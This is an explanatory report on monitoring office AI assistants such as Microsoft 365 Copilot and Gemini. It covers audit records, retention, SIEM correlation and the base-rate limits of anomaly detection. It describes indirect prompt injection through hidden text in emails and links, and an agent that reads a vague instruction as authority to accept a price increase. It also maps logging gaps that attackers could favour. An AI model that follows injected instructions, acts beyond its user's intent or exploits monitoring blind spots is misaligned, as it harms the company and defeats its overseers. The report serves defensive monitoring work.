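# Monitoring AI assistants in office software: what anomaly detection can and cannot catch

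## What an office AI assistant does and where it can be watched

An office AI assistant is a language model built into a company's mail, document and calendar software. It answers questions, summarises and drafts text using the messages and files its user can open. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office apps. Some assistants are also agents, which means they use tools to carry out several steps, such as searching the mailbox, writing a reply and booking a meeting, sometimes without a person starting each step.

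Companies have the same reasons to monitor these assistants as to monitor staff accounts and mail servers. Someone may use them to steal data or send fraudulent messages, and the assistants may also make mistakes. Monitoring means recording what the assistant did, and for whom, and searching those records for signs of these problems. This is awkward because even a trivial request leaves traces in several systems, and no single system holds them all.

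### One request, step by step

Suppose a purchasing clerk gets an email from a supplier who wants to move a delivery by two weeks. She opens it in Outlook and types "reply to this supplier" into Copilot.

The clerk has already signed in, and the identity layer recorded which account she used, when, and from what device and place. Microsoft says that Copilot follows a company's Conditional Access policies (rules about which devices and circumstances may connect) and its multifactor authentication requirements (a second proof of identity beyond the password). But the clerk signed in at nine and makes her request at three, so the identity layer may have nothing new to record when she makes it.

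Her prompt goes to the application layer, which records the assistant's own activity: requests, items read, tools called and drafts produced. (In networking, the same term means the top layer of internet protocols.) According to Microsoft, the log entry, called an audit record, can include the time, the Microsoft service and references to the files involved. Microsoft also stores the prompts and responses in the user's mailbox.

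Before passing those four words to the language model, Copilot searches the organisation's mail, chats and documents through an interface called Microsoft Graph and adds what it finds to the prompt. Microsoft calls this grounding. For the clerk, Copilot might add the earlier thread, the contract and a delivery schedule. The application layer can record this search, but the email layer cannot, because it checks messages only when people send, receive or open them. A mail filter that checked the supplier's message on arrival cannot detect that an assistant later read it alongside a contract.

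Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the model, and the response comes back to Outlook. Microsoft encrypts the data in transit, so a sensor on the company's network could at best detect a connection and its timing and size, but not what the clerk asked. The network layer is more useful for catching AI tools the company never approved, since traffic to an unfamiliar service may show that someone is using one. The endpoint layer, meaning software on the clerk's laptop, is also more useful for unapproved tools. For example, endpoint rules in Microsoft's Purview compliance suite can warn or block a user who tries to paste credit card numbers into an outside AI site.

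Once the clerk has a draft in Outlook, she can ask for another version or select Keep, edit the text and press Send, according to Microsoft's training material. The draft may already sound like her. Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* explains how to save standing instructions on length, tone and signature. The draft may also sound like somebody else. *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, includes a sample prompt that tells Copilot to apply a named colleague's tone.

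She changes a date and deletes a sentence in the message window, after the assistant has finished. The clearest trace of these edits is the difference between the stored response, from the application layer, and the sent message, from the email layer.

Finally, she sends the email, and the email layer can now inspect its recipient, links, attachments and wording. The message comes from a genuine account and goes to an existing business contact. It may not show whether a person wrote it or an assistant wrote it and a person glanced at it.

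An agent changes the end of this sequence. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email, schedules meetings and manages files, says that Cowork pauses before each sensitive action for the user to approve or cancel it. For an email, the approval dialog shows the full content, according to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*. The user can also choose "Don't ask again", which Microsoft says skips the prompt for similar actions in the current conversation. Cowork can then send later emails in that conversation without anyone looking at them first. These details come from Microsoft's descriptions of its own design, not from tests of how the product behaves.

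### Whose permissions the assistant uses

At every step above, the assistant worked with the clerk's permissions. Microsoft says Copilot "doesn't access data that the user doesn't have permission to access", and Cowork operates under the same limit. This protects files such as the board's minutes, which a clerk cannot open through the assistant unless she could already open them herself.

This limit protects against less than one might hope, though. Many people can open far more than they would ever find by browsing, and an assistant that searches everything at once makes that material easy to find. Microsoft offers weekly assessments to find such "oversharing". The limit also applies to the account, not the person using it. Whoever controls the clerk's account can use the assistant to search everything the clerk can open, and access control will treat each search as legitimate.

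### Four ways it goes wrong

In an **account takeover**, an outsider controls a genuine user's account and any assistant that comes with it. For example, the intruder signs in as the clerk, asks Copilot for every large open invoice, and has it draft a note telling the payments desk that a supplier has changed banks. This is business email compromise, which is fraud using email that poses as, or comes from, a trusted business account, usually to redirect a payment. The user's behaviour changes because a different person is typing, but the assistant still works as designed.

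**Misuse by an employee.** The clerk is leaving for a competitor and asks the assistant to compile what the company pays each supplier. Again, the user's behaviour changes, but much less. The same person is using her usual laptop and sign-in during her usual working hours. Only her questions differ, and even those may not if her job already involved comparing prices.

In **indirect prompt injection**, somebody hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The supplier's email might contain text that the clerk never notices but that changes the assistant's reply, even though she is working as usual. Microsoft's security blog describes an invented case in which a finance analyst opens an ordinary-looking link to a news article and asks an AI tool for a summary. An instruction hidden in the link tells the tool to make the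 summary highly negative. The analyst did nothing unsafe, and the tool sent no email and moved no data. The only problem was the summary's slant, which a monitor that watches for odd file access would have missed. The company had also not approved the tool, so the records of its official assistant would not have covered the episode.

**An action that nobody asked for.** No attacker is involved. The clerk writes "sort this out with the supplier", and the agent takes that as authority to accept a price increase. This isn't what she wanted, but it may still be normal behaviour for the agent. Microsoft warns that Cowork may misinterpret ambiguous or overly broad instructions and act against the user's intent. It also says in the same document that Cowork takes no autonomous action without user direction or approval. The two statements can both be true because a vague instruction still counts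 as user direction.

An action with no prompt behind it is only weak evidence of this last case, because unprompted actions are becoming common. Copilot can answer meeting invitations under standing instructions, as Vargas describes, and Cowork can run scheduled prompts. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox*, reports early-access features that triage email and reschedule conflicts before the user asks.

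Because the assistant works through the user's account, activity in all four cases can appear under the clerk's name. An investigator cannot tell from the account name alone whether to look for a thief, a disloyal employee, a poisoned email or a misunderstanding.

### Three ways of detecting

A fixed rule is a condition that someone wrote down in advance. For instance, Purview lets a company stop Copilot from processing files that carry a chosen sensitivity label. Fixed rules closely resemble signature-based detection in the older security literature, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) define in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* as comparing observed events with patterns that correspond to known threats. One of their examples is a log entry whose status code shows that someone has disabled auditing. They write that signatures are very effective against known threats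 but largely ineffective against unknown threats and many variants of known ones. A fixed rule also doesn't account for why someone wants access, so a rule that bars the assistant from confidential contracts blocks a clerk who needs them for work as well as a thief.

A classifier trained on known attacks can catch a reworded attack that an exact pattern would miss. Engineers give a program many examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns to score new cases by their resemblance to each group. Microsoft says that Cowork applies AI-based classifiers to both user prompts and generated responses. An attack that resembles nothing in the training set may get a harmless score. A classifier that reads only prompts also has little evidence of an account takeover when the intruder makes an ordinary request, such as "find the open invoices for this supplier".

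Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a baseline, which is a learned or stated description of normal activity for a user, a group or an agent. According to Scarfone and Mell, a system learns a baseline by monitoring typical activity for a training period, usually days and sometimes weeks, and building a profile of measurable habits, such as how many emails a user sends. It then compares current activity with thresholds derived from that profile. If the clerk normally makes a dozen requests a day about her own suppliers, two hundred contract lookups at midnight will stand out, even if nobody has seen that particular attack before.

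The costs are considerable, and Scarfone and Mell are frank about them:

- Harmless but unusual work sets off alerts. Their example is a monthly maintenance job that never ran during the training period; for the clerk it would be the end of the quarter.
- Malicious activity that is already under way during training becomes part of "normal".
- A fixed baseline goes stale as work changes, while one that updates constantly can absorb a sufficiently gradual change for the worse.
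- Analysts often struggle to work out why a particular alert fired.

Stating the baseline in advance, rather than learning it, avoids some of these problems. Scarfone and Mell separately describe a method that checks whether a communication protocol's commands come in a permissible order, for example whether a user logs in before asking for files. A similar check for an agent would test whether an approval precedes every email it sends. This check needs no training period, but it must allow for users who have chosen "Don't ask again".

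Scarfone and Mell's guide is old and has no successor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it, drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft because the comments on it no longer fitted the technologies or threats, according to NIST's page for the guide. The guide's definitions have held up better than its examples, but it could not anticipate the choice between a baseline for the user and one for the assistant. A profile of the clerk is suited to detecting a takeover of her account and, with luck, misuse. Detecting an injected instruction requires a profile of the assistant, because the clerk's own behavior does not change.

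### How to score a detector

Take 1,000 assistant sessions, 10 of them harmful, and a detector that flags 28 sessions in all.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 20 | 970 | 990 |

Recall is the share of harmful events that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful, here 8 of 28, or about 29%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags, here 20 of 990, or about 2%.

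The last two figures are easy to confuse, and a sales page can exploit that. This detector has a false-positive rate of 2%, and 71% of its alerts are false. Both statements are correct. Someone buying the product will probably remember the 2%, while the analyst who works through the alerts lives with the 71%. (One harmful session in a hundred is also a generous assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic; with rarer attacks precision falls further.)

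Scarfone and Mell write that, in most cases, reducing false positives increases the number of missed attacks, and vice versa. Many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks, so their analysts spend more time checking false positives.

### What happens to an alert

An alert typically carries only basic information about an event, so the security team first has to gather the rest. For the clerk's midnight lookups, an analyst would check the sign-in, read the prompts, see which files Copilot opened and whether any email followed, and quite possibly phone her. If the explanation is innocent, the analyst closes the alert and may adjust the detector so that it doesn't flag the same activity again. If it isn't, the team blocks the account or cuts its permissions, and warns whoever received the messages. A review afterwards is also worthwhile. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations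 for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) notes that such a review can reveal, among other things, attacker techniques that the detection tools are not flagging.

Visiting each system in turn is slow for an analyst, so the logs can be sent to a central system, or SIEM (security information and event management). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as software or an appliance that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network for security purposes. A well-configured SIEM applies a baseline, rules and filters to the combined data and raises alerts. It can also link events from different layers. A sign-in from a new device, a burst of invoice searches and an email about changed bank details may each look tolerable alone, but they are much more suspicious when they happen in one account within ten minutes. In Microsoft's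 news-summary scenario, the company's own SIEM, Sentinel, correlates AI activity, external links and file interactions.

A SIEM can only correlate the logs it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a company that forwards logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers and so has a blind spot for events on the other two. A company that forwards its sign-in and email logs but not its assistant's audit records has a similar blind spot. But forwarding everything produces a flood of false positives, which leads to "alert fatigue", in which teams miss real events or respond late. The agency considers this the more common of the two problems.

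Some companies also automate the response. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs prepared playbooks that can revoke a user's credentials or quarantine a machine as soon as an alert arrives. This is fast enough to keep up with an automated attack, but the platform also acts on false alerts. The same guidance warns that a badly configured platform may treat regular behaviour as an incident and disrupt the business. For example, the clerk could be locked out of her account on the last day of the quarter because she asked about too many contracts.

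## What the activity logs record and leave out

An anomaly detector can work only from the records an office assistant leaves. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good main example because Microsoft documents its audit records in detail and people outside the company have tested them. The records contain detailed information about who used the assistant and which items it opened, but they omit the text of the user's request and Copilot's answer. A company that wants that text has to retrieve it from a different location, using different permissions.

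### The interaction record, field by field

Microsoft includes Copilot logging in the standard tier of Purview's audit service, so any company with auditing switched on gets an entry each time someone uses Copilot, without further setup. An entry typically covers one prompt and its response or responses. Among other fields, it records the user's account and the time, and it can include the user's region.

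The `AppHost` field records the program in which the user was working, such as Word or Teams. Outlook has three values: one for Copilot in Outlook generally, one for text that Copilot writes directly into a message, and one for the side pane. Microsoft's descriptions of all three include help with drafting, so an analyst can't reliably use them to count AI-written emails, and the field gives only a rough idea of what the user was doing.

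`AccessedResources` lists the items Copilot opened to answer the request. For each file, email or chat message, the entry can include an identifier, a name, a web address and a type. It also records the action, usually read, create or modify, and whether it succeeded. If a company policy stopped Copilot from using the item, the entry can identify that policy. An analyst may be more interested in repeated blocked attempts to open salary files than in many successful reads.

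Each item can also have a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that a company puts on a document to control its handling. The entry contains the label's ID, a long string of letters and digits, so the analyst needs the company's list of labels to translate it.

If the user was working with an agent, the entry can include the agent's name, identifier and version. Another field records the name, version and provider of the underlying language model. These details are useful for a baseline of the assistant's own behaviour, since an agent that starts opening twice as many files may have recently been updated.

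`AISystemPlugin` is the closest thing to a list of tool calls. It identifies the plugins, or add-on functions, involved in the interaction. For example, the value `BingWebSearch` means that Copilot searched the public web. Microsoft lists a name, an ID and a version for each plugin, but no field for what Copilot sent to it, so an analyst can tell that a search took place but not what the search terms were.

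Two flags come from Microsoft's own attack detectors. `XPIADetected` marks an item in which Microsoft detected indirect prompt injection, which it calls a "cross prompt injection attack". `JailbreakDetected` marks a prompt as a suspected attempt to bypass the model's safety rules. The injection flag is particularly helpful because it identifies the exact email or file that contained the suspicious text. Both flags are true-or-false values with no score or explanation. An item marked false may still contain an attack that the detector missed. A true value also doesn't establish that Copilot followed the hidden instruction.

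The device is harder to find. An undated lab guide from Microsoft warns that the audit details for Copilot omit the device's identity. The version of the log that Microsoft provides in Azure Monitor, its log-analysis service, does include the client's IP address. For the rest, an analyst has to turn to the sign-in log. Soto, in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, shows what that adds. In his test environment, sign-in entries revealed that one account had reached Copilot from a Mac and a Windows machine within a short time, that the company managed neither machine, and that no access policy had applied. (Soto works for Splunk, which sells software for exactly this kind of analysis.)

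### Reading one record

Suppose the purchasing clerk asks Copilot at three in the afternoon to reply to her supplier. The entry might look like this, with invented values and most fields left out:

```
{
  "CreationTime": "2026-09-14T15:04:12",
  "UserId": "clerk@example.com",
  "Operation": "CopilotInteraction",
  "AppHost": "OutlookSidepane",
  "AccessedResources": [
    { "Type": "email", "Action": "Read",
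      "ID": "AAMk...x7Q", "XPIADetected": false },
    { "Type": "docx", "Action": "Read",
      "Name": "Supply contract 2026.docx",
      "SensitivityLabelId": "9c02...e1" }
  ],
  "Messages": [
    { "ID": "1789...204", "isPrompt": true,
      "JailbreakDetected": false },
    { "ID": "1789...731", "isPrompt": false }
  ]
}
```

An analyst can conclude from this that the clerk's account used Copilot in Outlook just after three, that Copilot read an email and a labelled contract, and that Microsoft's detectors did not flag the email or the prompt. If the contract belongs to a different supplier, the analyst has reason to ask why Copilot read it. A few months of such entries are more useful than one because they show how many items Copilot usually opens for this account, with which labels and at what hours.

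The entry leaves most of an investigator's next questions unanswered. It could be the same whether the clerk asked for a polite reply or for every price in the contract. Copilot may have opened the contract without using anything from it. The entry also doesn't establish that the clerk was the one typing, or that an email followed.

Activity counts also depend on which items are included and how the source groups them. *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (2026), from Office 365 for IT Pros, an independent publication for Microsoft 365 administrators, includes one user's Copilot history for the month to 4 June 2026. Of its 1,071 items, 346 were prompts and 128 (about 12%) were automatic, a category that includes the summaries Copilot produces for Word documents. These figures come from an export that lists prompts and responses separately, whereas an audit entry groups them,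 so the two sources will give different totals for the same activity. A baseline that counts automatic items as requests could make a morning spent on long documents look like a burst of questions.

### Where the wording is

Microsoft's pages are unclear on whether the audit log contains the text of prompts. Its overview of Purview for Copilot, used in the previous section, states that the log captures "prompts and responses". But *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a Microsoft employee's post on the company's security blog, states that the log includes neither. The field reference supports this, since its sample entry has a number for each message and a marker that distinguishes prompts from responses, but no text. *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (CIAOPS, 2026), a practitioner's guide to searching the log, also tells readers not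 to expect the wording there.

The copy in the clerk's mailbox is stored in a hidden folder with the compliance copies of her Teams chats, and she can't open that folder in Outlook. Investigators normally retrieve the copy with Purview's eDiscovery tool, which companies use to collect evidence for legal cases. They open a case, select the clerk's mailbox, limit the search to Copilot activity and set a date range.

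A keyword search returns only the items that contain the word, davidrobbins explains, so a search for "bank details" might find the clerk's question and miss Copilot's answer, or the reverse. A premium option adds the rest of the conversation within twelve hours on either side of each match. Another collects the files that the conversation refers to, but makes the export much larger.

Copilot Pages, the editable documents that Copilot generates, are stored in SharePoint, so an order to preserve the clerk's mailbox doesn't cover them. Copilot's memories, the facts it saves about a user to personalise later answers, are stored as hidden contact cards among her contacts. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories saved from it, and legal holds don't protect memories. An investigator who wants to know which memories Copilot had stored on the day of an incident may therefore find only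 the current ones. As of August 2026, Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM569612* (2026) listed retention and earlier versions of memories as still in development.

A company can build its own agents in Copilot Studio and collect their telemetry, including user messages and the agent's replies. According to Sayali-MSFT (2026), a Microsoft moderator answering a customer's question, this telemetry omits the agent's intermediate search queries and the sources it considered and discarded. An analyst therefore can't use the telemetry to trace how the agent reached its answer.

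### Who may read it

Soto gives two reasons for keeping the text out of the audit log. Prompts can contain confidential or personal information, and a log that many administrators can search would expose it. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could also harvest the whole company's questions and answers from one place. He points out that Microsoft also leaves email subject lines and message bodies out of the audit log. The design seems sound, but a detector that reads only the audit log cannot compare what the clerk asked with what Copilot did.

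A person needs one of two audit roles to search the audit log, according to CIAOPS. Microsoft requires anyone reading prompts and responses in Purview's activity view to belong to a separate group, Content Explorer Content Viewers. Communication Compliance, the Purview tool that checks messages for harassment or leaks, also covers Copilot prompts and replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default.

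The separation has weakened in places. Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that from May 2026 analysts using its insider-risk tool could read the prompts and responses behind a warning even while the tool hides the user's name. This helps analysts tell theft from ordinary work, but a prompt such as "draft my reply to Hansen about the March delivery" may still identify its author. Administrators can also collect Copilot diagnostic logs to send to Microsoft, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Open Nature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Diagnostic Logs* points out that these contain prompts and responses in plain text.

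### Exporting the text

eDiscovery suits an investigation of one person, but a detector needs a steady supply of data from everyone. For this Microsoft offers an export interface, the AI interaction history API, through which a company's security software can fetch prompts, responses and references to the items Copilot used.

Part of the cost of exporting Copilot interactions is licences. According to Microsoft, the users whose interactions a company exports should have Copilot licences, and access may require the paid Copilot add-on, depending on the company's configuration. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* reports that at the launch in 2025, even the account running the export needed a licence. It also found the interface slow, with a limit of 100 records per request, compared with up to 1,000 for other audit interfaces.

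Extracting the assistant's answers also takes work. Office 365 for IT Pros found in 2026 that the main text field of a response often contains only a pointer to an attachment, which holds the actual answer and which the software must unpack and clean.

The interface also never returns interactions from personal Microsoft accounts or from AI features that don't save to the history service. Office 365 for IT Pros found that it omits the free version of Copilot too, although eDiscovery covers it. Its coverage of Outlook is unclear. An older copy of Microsoft's documentation names Outlook in its introduction but leaves it out of the list of applications a company can select, and describes everything off that list as unsupported. Only one of the month's 1,071 items came from Outlook. That user may prefer to write his own email, but a company that cares about email fraud should check what its export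 returns for Outlook before relying on it.

Once an administrator grants this permission to a piece of software, the software can read Copilot interactions across the company. A firm that copies every prompt into its SIEM gives its detectors much more data to analyze. It also recreates the single store of sensitive text that Soto warns against, so it needs to guard the SIEM accordingly.

### How long the traces last

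Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, a practitioner's account, reports that Microsoft keeps them for up to 365 days for companies with the more expensive E5 licence.

The company sets a separate retention period for the text. In Microsoft's example, a policy retains messages for 30 days and then deletes them. If the clerk deletes her conversation on day 10, it disappears from her screen but moves to another hidden folder, where eDiscovery can still find it. After day 30 it stays there at least one more day, and then a cleaning job that typically takes one to seven days permanently deletes it. Because deletion has several such stages, even a policy of deleting after one day can take 16 days to finish. A legal hold suspends permanent deletion altogether. If the clerk leaves the company and somebody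 deletes her account, Microsoft moves any messages still subject to retention into an inactive mailbox, which investigators can search.

The two retention periods can differ. Under that 30-day policy and the default 180 days for audit records, an investigator who learns of a fraud after three months could see which contracts Copilot had opened for the clerk's account, but not what anyone had asked about them. Such a delay is realistic because many frauds come to light only when the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice.

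It isn't clear which retention policy determines how long Copilot responses in Outlook are kept. davidrobbins lists one retention setting for all Copilot prompts and responses, while Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*, a training page, puts Copilot responses in Outlook under the ordinary email policy. A company that keeps email and Copilot data for different periods would do well to test which policy applies.

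### Other suppliers

Google divides its records differently. Gemini, its assistant, is available both as a separate app and inside Gmail, Docs and the other Workspace programs.

According to Google (2024), Drive, its file store, logs one event for each file Gemini reads to answer a question. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) introduced a similar event for email content. A third log covers the use of Gemini's features, and Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the person, the program, the time and the action among its attributes. The actions in Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* include suggesting full replies, and a more recent copy of the list adds the automatic proofreading of Gmail drafts. Google's log can therefore show which feature was used, whereas an analyst relying on Microsoft's host field has to guess whether the clerk was drafting or summarising.

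To see the wording of conversations in the Gemini app, companies can search them in Vault, Google's tool for legal evidence. Google (2025) explained that companies can also export the conversations. According to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*, they can keep them even if the user deletes them. But when Google (2026) extended retention rules and legal holds to the app, it excluded Gemini features inside other programs, such as "Help me write" in Gmail. Interactions with those features "are not retained in the same manner", although they are the part of the record an investigator would most want for email drafts.

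| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini in Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | In the user's mailbox, searchable through eDiscovery | Gemini app: searchable through Vault. Features inside Gmail and Docs: outside Vault's Gemini app rules |
| Items read | Listed in the interaction record | Separate events in the Drive and Gmail logs |
| Drafts | Text stored as a response | Gemini app: text stored as a response. Gmail: events for features such as suggested replies |
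| Tool calls | Name, ID and version of plugins | Named actions, such as adding an event to the calendar |
| Retention | Audit records 180 days by default; text as the company's policy sets | Feature log up to 180 days; Gemini app text as Vault rules set |

Many companies also have staff who use ChatGPT or Claude. Microsoft can bring some of this activity into Purview, with separate record types for outside AI tools that the company has deployed and for those it hasn't. It charges for outside tools by the number of audit records and keeps those records for 180 days. To keep the text as well, the company must set up a collection policy that captures content. Microsoft's retention policies can then cover prompts and responses from ChatGPT Enterprise, consumer ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Claude isn't named, though it might qualify under the general category for AI apps registered with Entra,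 Microsoft's identity service. Two companies with the same ChatGPT subscription could hold very different evidence, because one might have every prompt and the other only a list of visits. Any records the suppliers export themselves are separate from those in Purview.

### From the draft to the sent message

Suppose a fraudulent email about new bank details was sent from the clerk's account, and the investigator wants to know whether Copilot wrote it. Microsoft describes no field in the interaction record that is meant to hold the sent email's identifier.

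A separate record type, `CopilotResponseExported`, comes closest to showing whether someone used Copilot's answer. Microsoft says it covers cases where users export or copy Copilot's text from the app, which would at least suggest that they meant to use it. Microsoft's description doesn't mention the Keep button in Outlook or where the copied text ends up. Google's feature log has a similar limit because it records the name of an action, a person and a time, which don't identify a message.

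When Copilot in Outlook creates new content from a labelled item, the new content inherits the item's sensitivity label. If the fraudulent email has the same "Confidential" label as a contract that Copilot opened two minutes earlier, that is a weak hint that Copilot used the contract to write the email. The hint is weak because people also apply labels by hand and can override inherited ones.

Otherwise the investigator has to match the two by retrieving Copilot's stored responses for that account and the sent mail, then looking for similar wording at similar times. This works well if the clerk sent the draft immediately, but badly if she kept it overnight and rewrote half of it, or if the company's retention policy has already deleted the response.

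### When records are missing

Two independent checks found that the log had not always contained everything described in Microsoft's documentation. Tony Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported that some Copilot records had lacked details of the files Copilot used, and that Microsoft had fixed the fault by August 2025. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reported that Copilot Studio had failed to log four kinds of administrative change to agents.

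In the file case, a single retest in the Office 365 for IT Pros article of the same name found the expected files in the new records. Microsoft did not tell customers that earlier records might be incomplete, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary. In the Copilot Studio case, Microsoft reproduced the fault, rated it "important" and had all four events logging by October 2025. By November, Datadog had found two of them unreliable again, but Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce this. The original fault is therefore confirmed, but the only evidence for the relapse is Datadog's own tests, and Datadog sells detections that use these logs.

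In Topedia's test, the log of administrative changes included only agents from Copilot Studio, leaving out Microsoft's ready-made agents, SharePoint agents and those from other suppliers.

Missing records cap a detector's recall. If a share *c* of harmful sessions leaves a usable record, and the detector flags a share *r* of those, its true recall is *c* × *r*. The detector in the previous section flagged 8 of 10 harmful sessions. If another 6 had left no record, its true recall would be 8 of 16, or 50%. The company would probably still believe that recall was 80%, because it can test a detector only on sessions it knows about.

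The formula also doesn't show how uneven the loss can be. If a log drops one entry in a hundred at random, a detector works almost as well as before. But if the log drops the file names from one kind of request, a detector that looks for unusual files can't catch those requests, however sensitive its settings. Attackers who learn of such a gap will prefer that kind of request, so the missing share is likely to be larger among harmful sessions than among harmless ones.

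Gaps in the logs also distort the baseline. A detector that learned the clerk's habits from records with files missing would treat too low a number as normal. Once the supplier repairs the log, her ordinary work looks like a surge and sets off false alarms. An event that is logged only some of the time is worse, because neither its presence nor its absence means much. For example, if a rule requires approval before every email an agent sends, a missing approval record triggers a false alarm, while a missing record of the email can hide a real violation.

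A company can test for these gaps itself. Datadog's staff carried out actions that Microsoft's documentation said would be logged, waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, and then searched for them. It makes sense to repeat such a test regularly, because the Copilot Studio gaps reappeared within weeks of a successful retest. A company can also compare two records of the same activity. After the August 2025 fix, Office 365 for IT Pros found the list of consulted files in both the audit record and the mailbox copy, so a file that appears in only one of them suggests a fault.

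The 24-hour wait can also delay detection. Some of Datadog's entries arrived within half an hour, but an analyst can't treat an event as missing until the full day has passed. By then, someone may already have made a payment because of an email with false bank details.

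## What theory says about finding rare misuse in normal activity

Even if a company had a complete record of every Copilot interaction, it would still have to find a handful of harmful ones among hundreds of thousands. How well it can do this depends on how rare the attacks are and how much they look like ordinary work in the log. The mathematics of both factors is simple and applies to any detector.

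### Profiles and scores

Anomaly detection rests on the hypothesis, set out in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Denning, 1987), that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so unusual patterns of use can reveal an attack. In Denning's examples, someone with a stolen password may sign in at a different hour or from a different place than the real user, and an employee who leaks documents may send them to a printer he doesn't normally use. A Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function, may use more processor time than the program it replaced. Detecting the Trojan horse requires a profile of the program rather than the person using it, and detecting an instruction injected into Copilot similarly requires a profile of Copilot.

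In Denning's model, a profile consists of measures and a statistical description of each measure's usual values. For the purchasing clerk, a system might measure the number of requests she makes per day, the time between them and the number of files Copilot opens for her. It might also record which suppliers those files concern and the usual order of Copilot's actions.

For a count, the simplest score is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose the clerk makes 12 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4. A day with 20 requests scores 2, and a night with 200 contract lookups scores 47. Denning noted that at most 1/*d*² of values can lie more than *d* standard deviations from the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4, that limit is 6.25%. If the clerk's daily counts followed a bell curve, the actual share would be about 0.006%. Office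 work rarely follows a bell curve because of holidays and quarter ends, so a company that wants to know its false-positive rate has to measure it.

Items and sequences need a different score, usually based on how improbable they are. If one in 500 of the clerk's requests involves another buyer's supplier, such a request scores higher than one about her own. If Copilot usually drafts a reply after searching her mailbox and almost never emails a new recipient straight away, a search followed by such an email scores high even if both steps are common. *TraceAegis* (2025), a design for monitoring agents, applies this to the order of tool calls and to each tool's inputs and outputs. It takes this data from network logs because whoever monitors an agent often can't see its prompts and reasoning.

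A good profile also scores measures together, because sixty files in a day is unremarkable if the clerk made forty requests but worth checking if the clerk made only three.

### Two harmful interactions in 200,000

In an invented example, a company's staff make 200,000 Copilot interactions a day, of which 2 are harmful, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, the detector flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 harmful interactions and 199,998 × 0.001, or about 200, harmless ones. Its precision is 1.8 / 201.8, or about 0.9%, so an analyst would close more than a hundred false alerts for each real one.

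In general, if a share *p* of events is harmful, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would still be only 1% if the detector caught both harmful interactions every day. To reach 50% precision, the company would have to cut false alarms to 1.8 a day, a false-positive rate of 0.0009%, or about one in 111,000. Two harmful interactions a day is also a lot. With two a month, the same detector would raise about 6,000 false alarms and 1.8 true ones a month.

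Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made the argument well known in computer security in 2000. He imagined a small network with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Treating every ten records as one event, he calculated that a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70% and the same false-positive rate, 58% of alerts would be real. He made clear that his inputs were assumptions, since hardly anyone had measured how often intrusions happen.

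The number of false alerts analysts will tolerate is also uncertain. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on research on the operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. All the anomaly detectors he found published results for had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for his scenario. Those detectors are now decades old, and he stressed that nobody had proved the standard unreachable. But he also expected intrusions to make up a smaller share of records over time, because faster computers produce more records without producing more intruders. AI assistants continue that trend, particularly when agents run on a schedule.

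A vendor can also use the low base rate to make a detector's results sound like a guarantee. About 99.9999% of the roughly 199,800 interactions that the invented detector leaves unflagged each day are harmless, but a detector that never flagged anything would achieve 99.999%.

### Scoring accounts instead of interactions

One way to improve the sum is to have fewer things to score. Suppose the 200,000 interactions come from 40,000 sessions and 10,000 accounts, and the two harmful ones occur in different accounts. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the figures become:

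| What the detector scores | False alarms a day | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 200 | 0.9% | 1 in 111,000 |
| Sessions | 40 | 4% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Accounts | 10 | 15% | 1 in 5,600 |

Judging whole accounts instead of single interactions reduces false alarms only if the detector weighs the day's evidence together, so that one odd request counts for little and ten related ones count for a lot. Suppose the company instead keeps its old detector and flags an account whenever any of its 20 daily interactions looks suspicious. Each account then has 20 chances of a false alarm, so the false-positive rate per account rises to about 2% and the company is back to nearly 200 false alarms a day. This assumes that false alarms occur at random rather than clustering in a few busy accounts.

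This suits detecting an account takeover because, as Axelsson accepted, an intruder posing as a user might affect considerably more records than his scenario assumed. It is much less suited to detecting a single poisoned email, because one harmful interaction may go unnoticed among the other nineteen that day.

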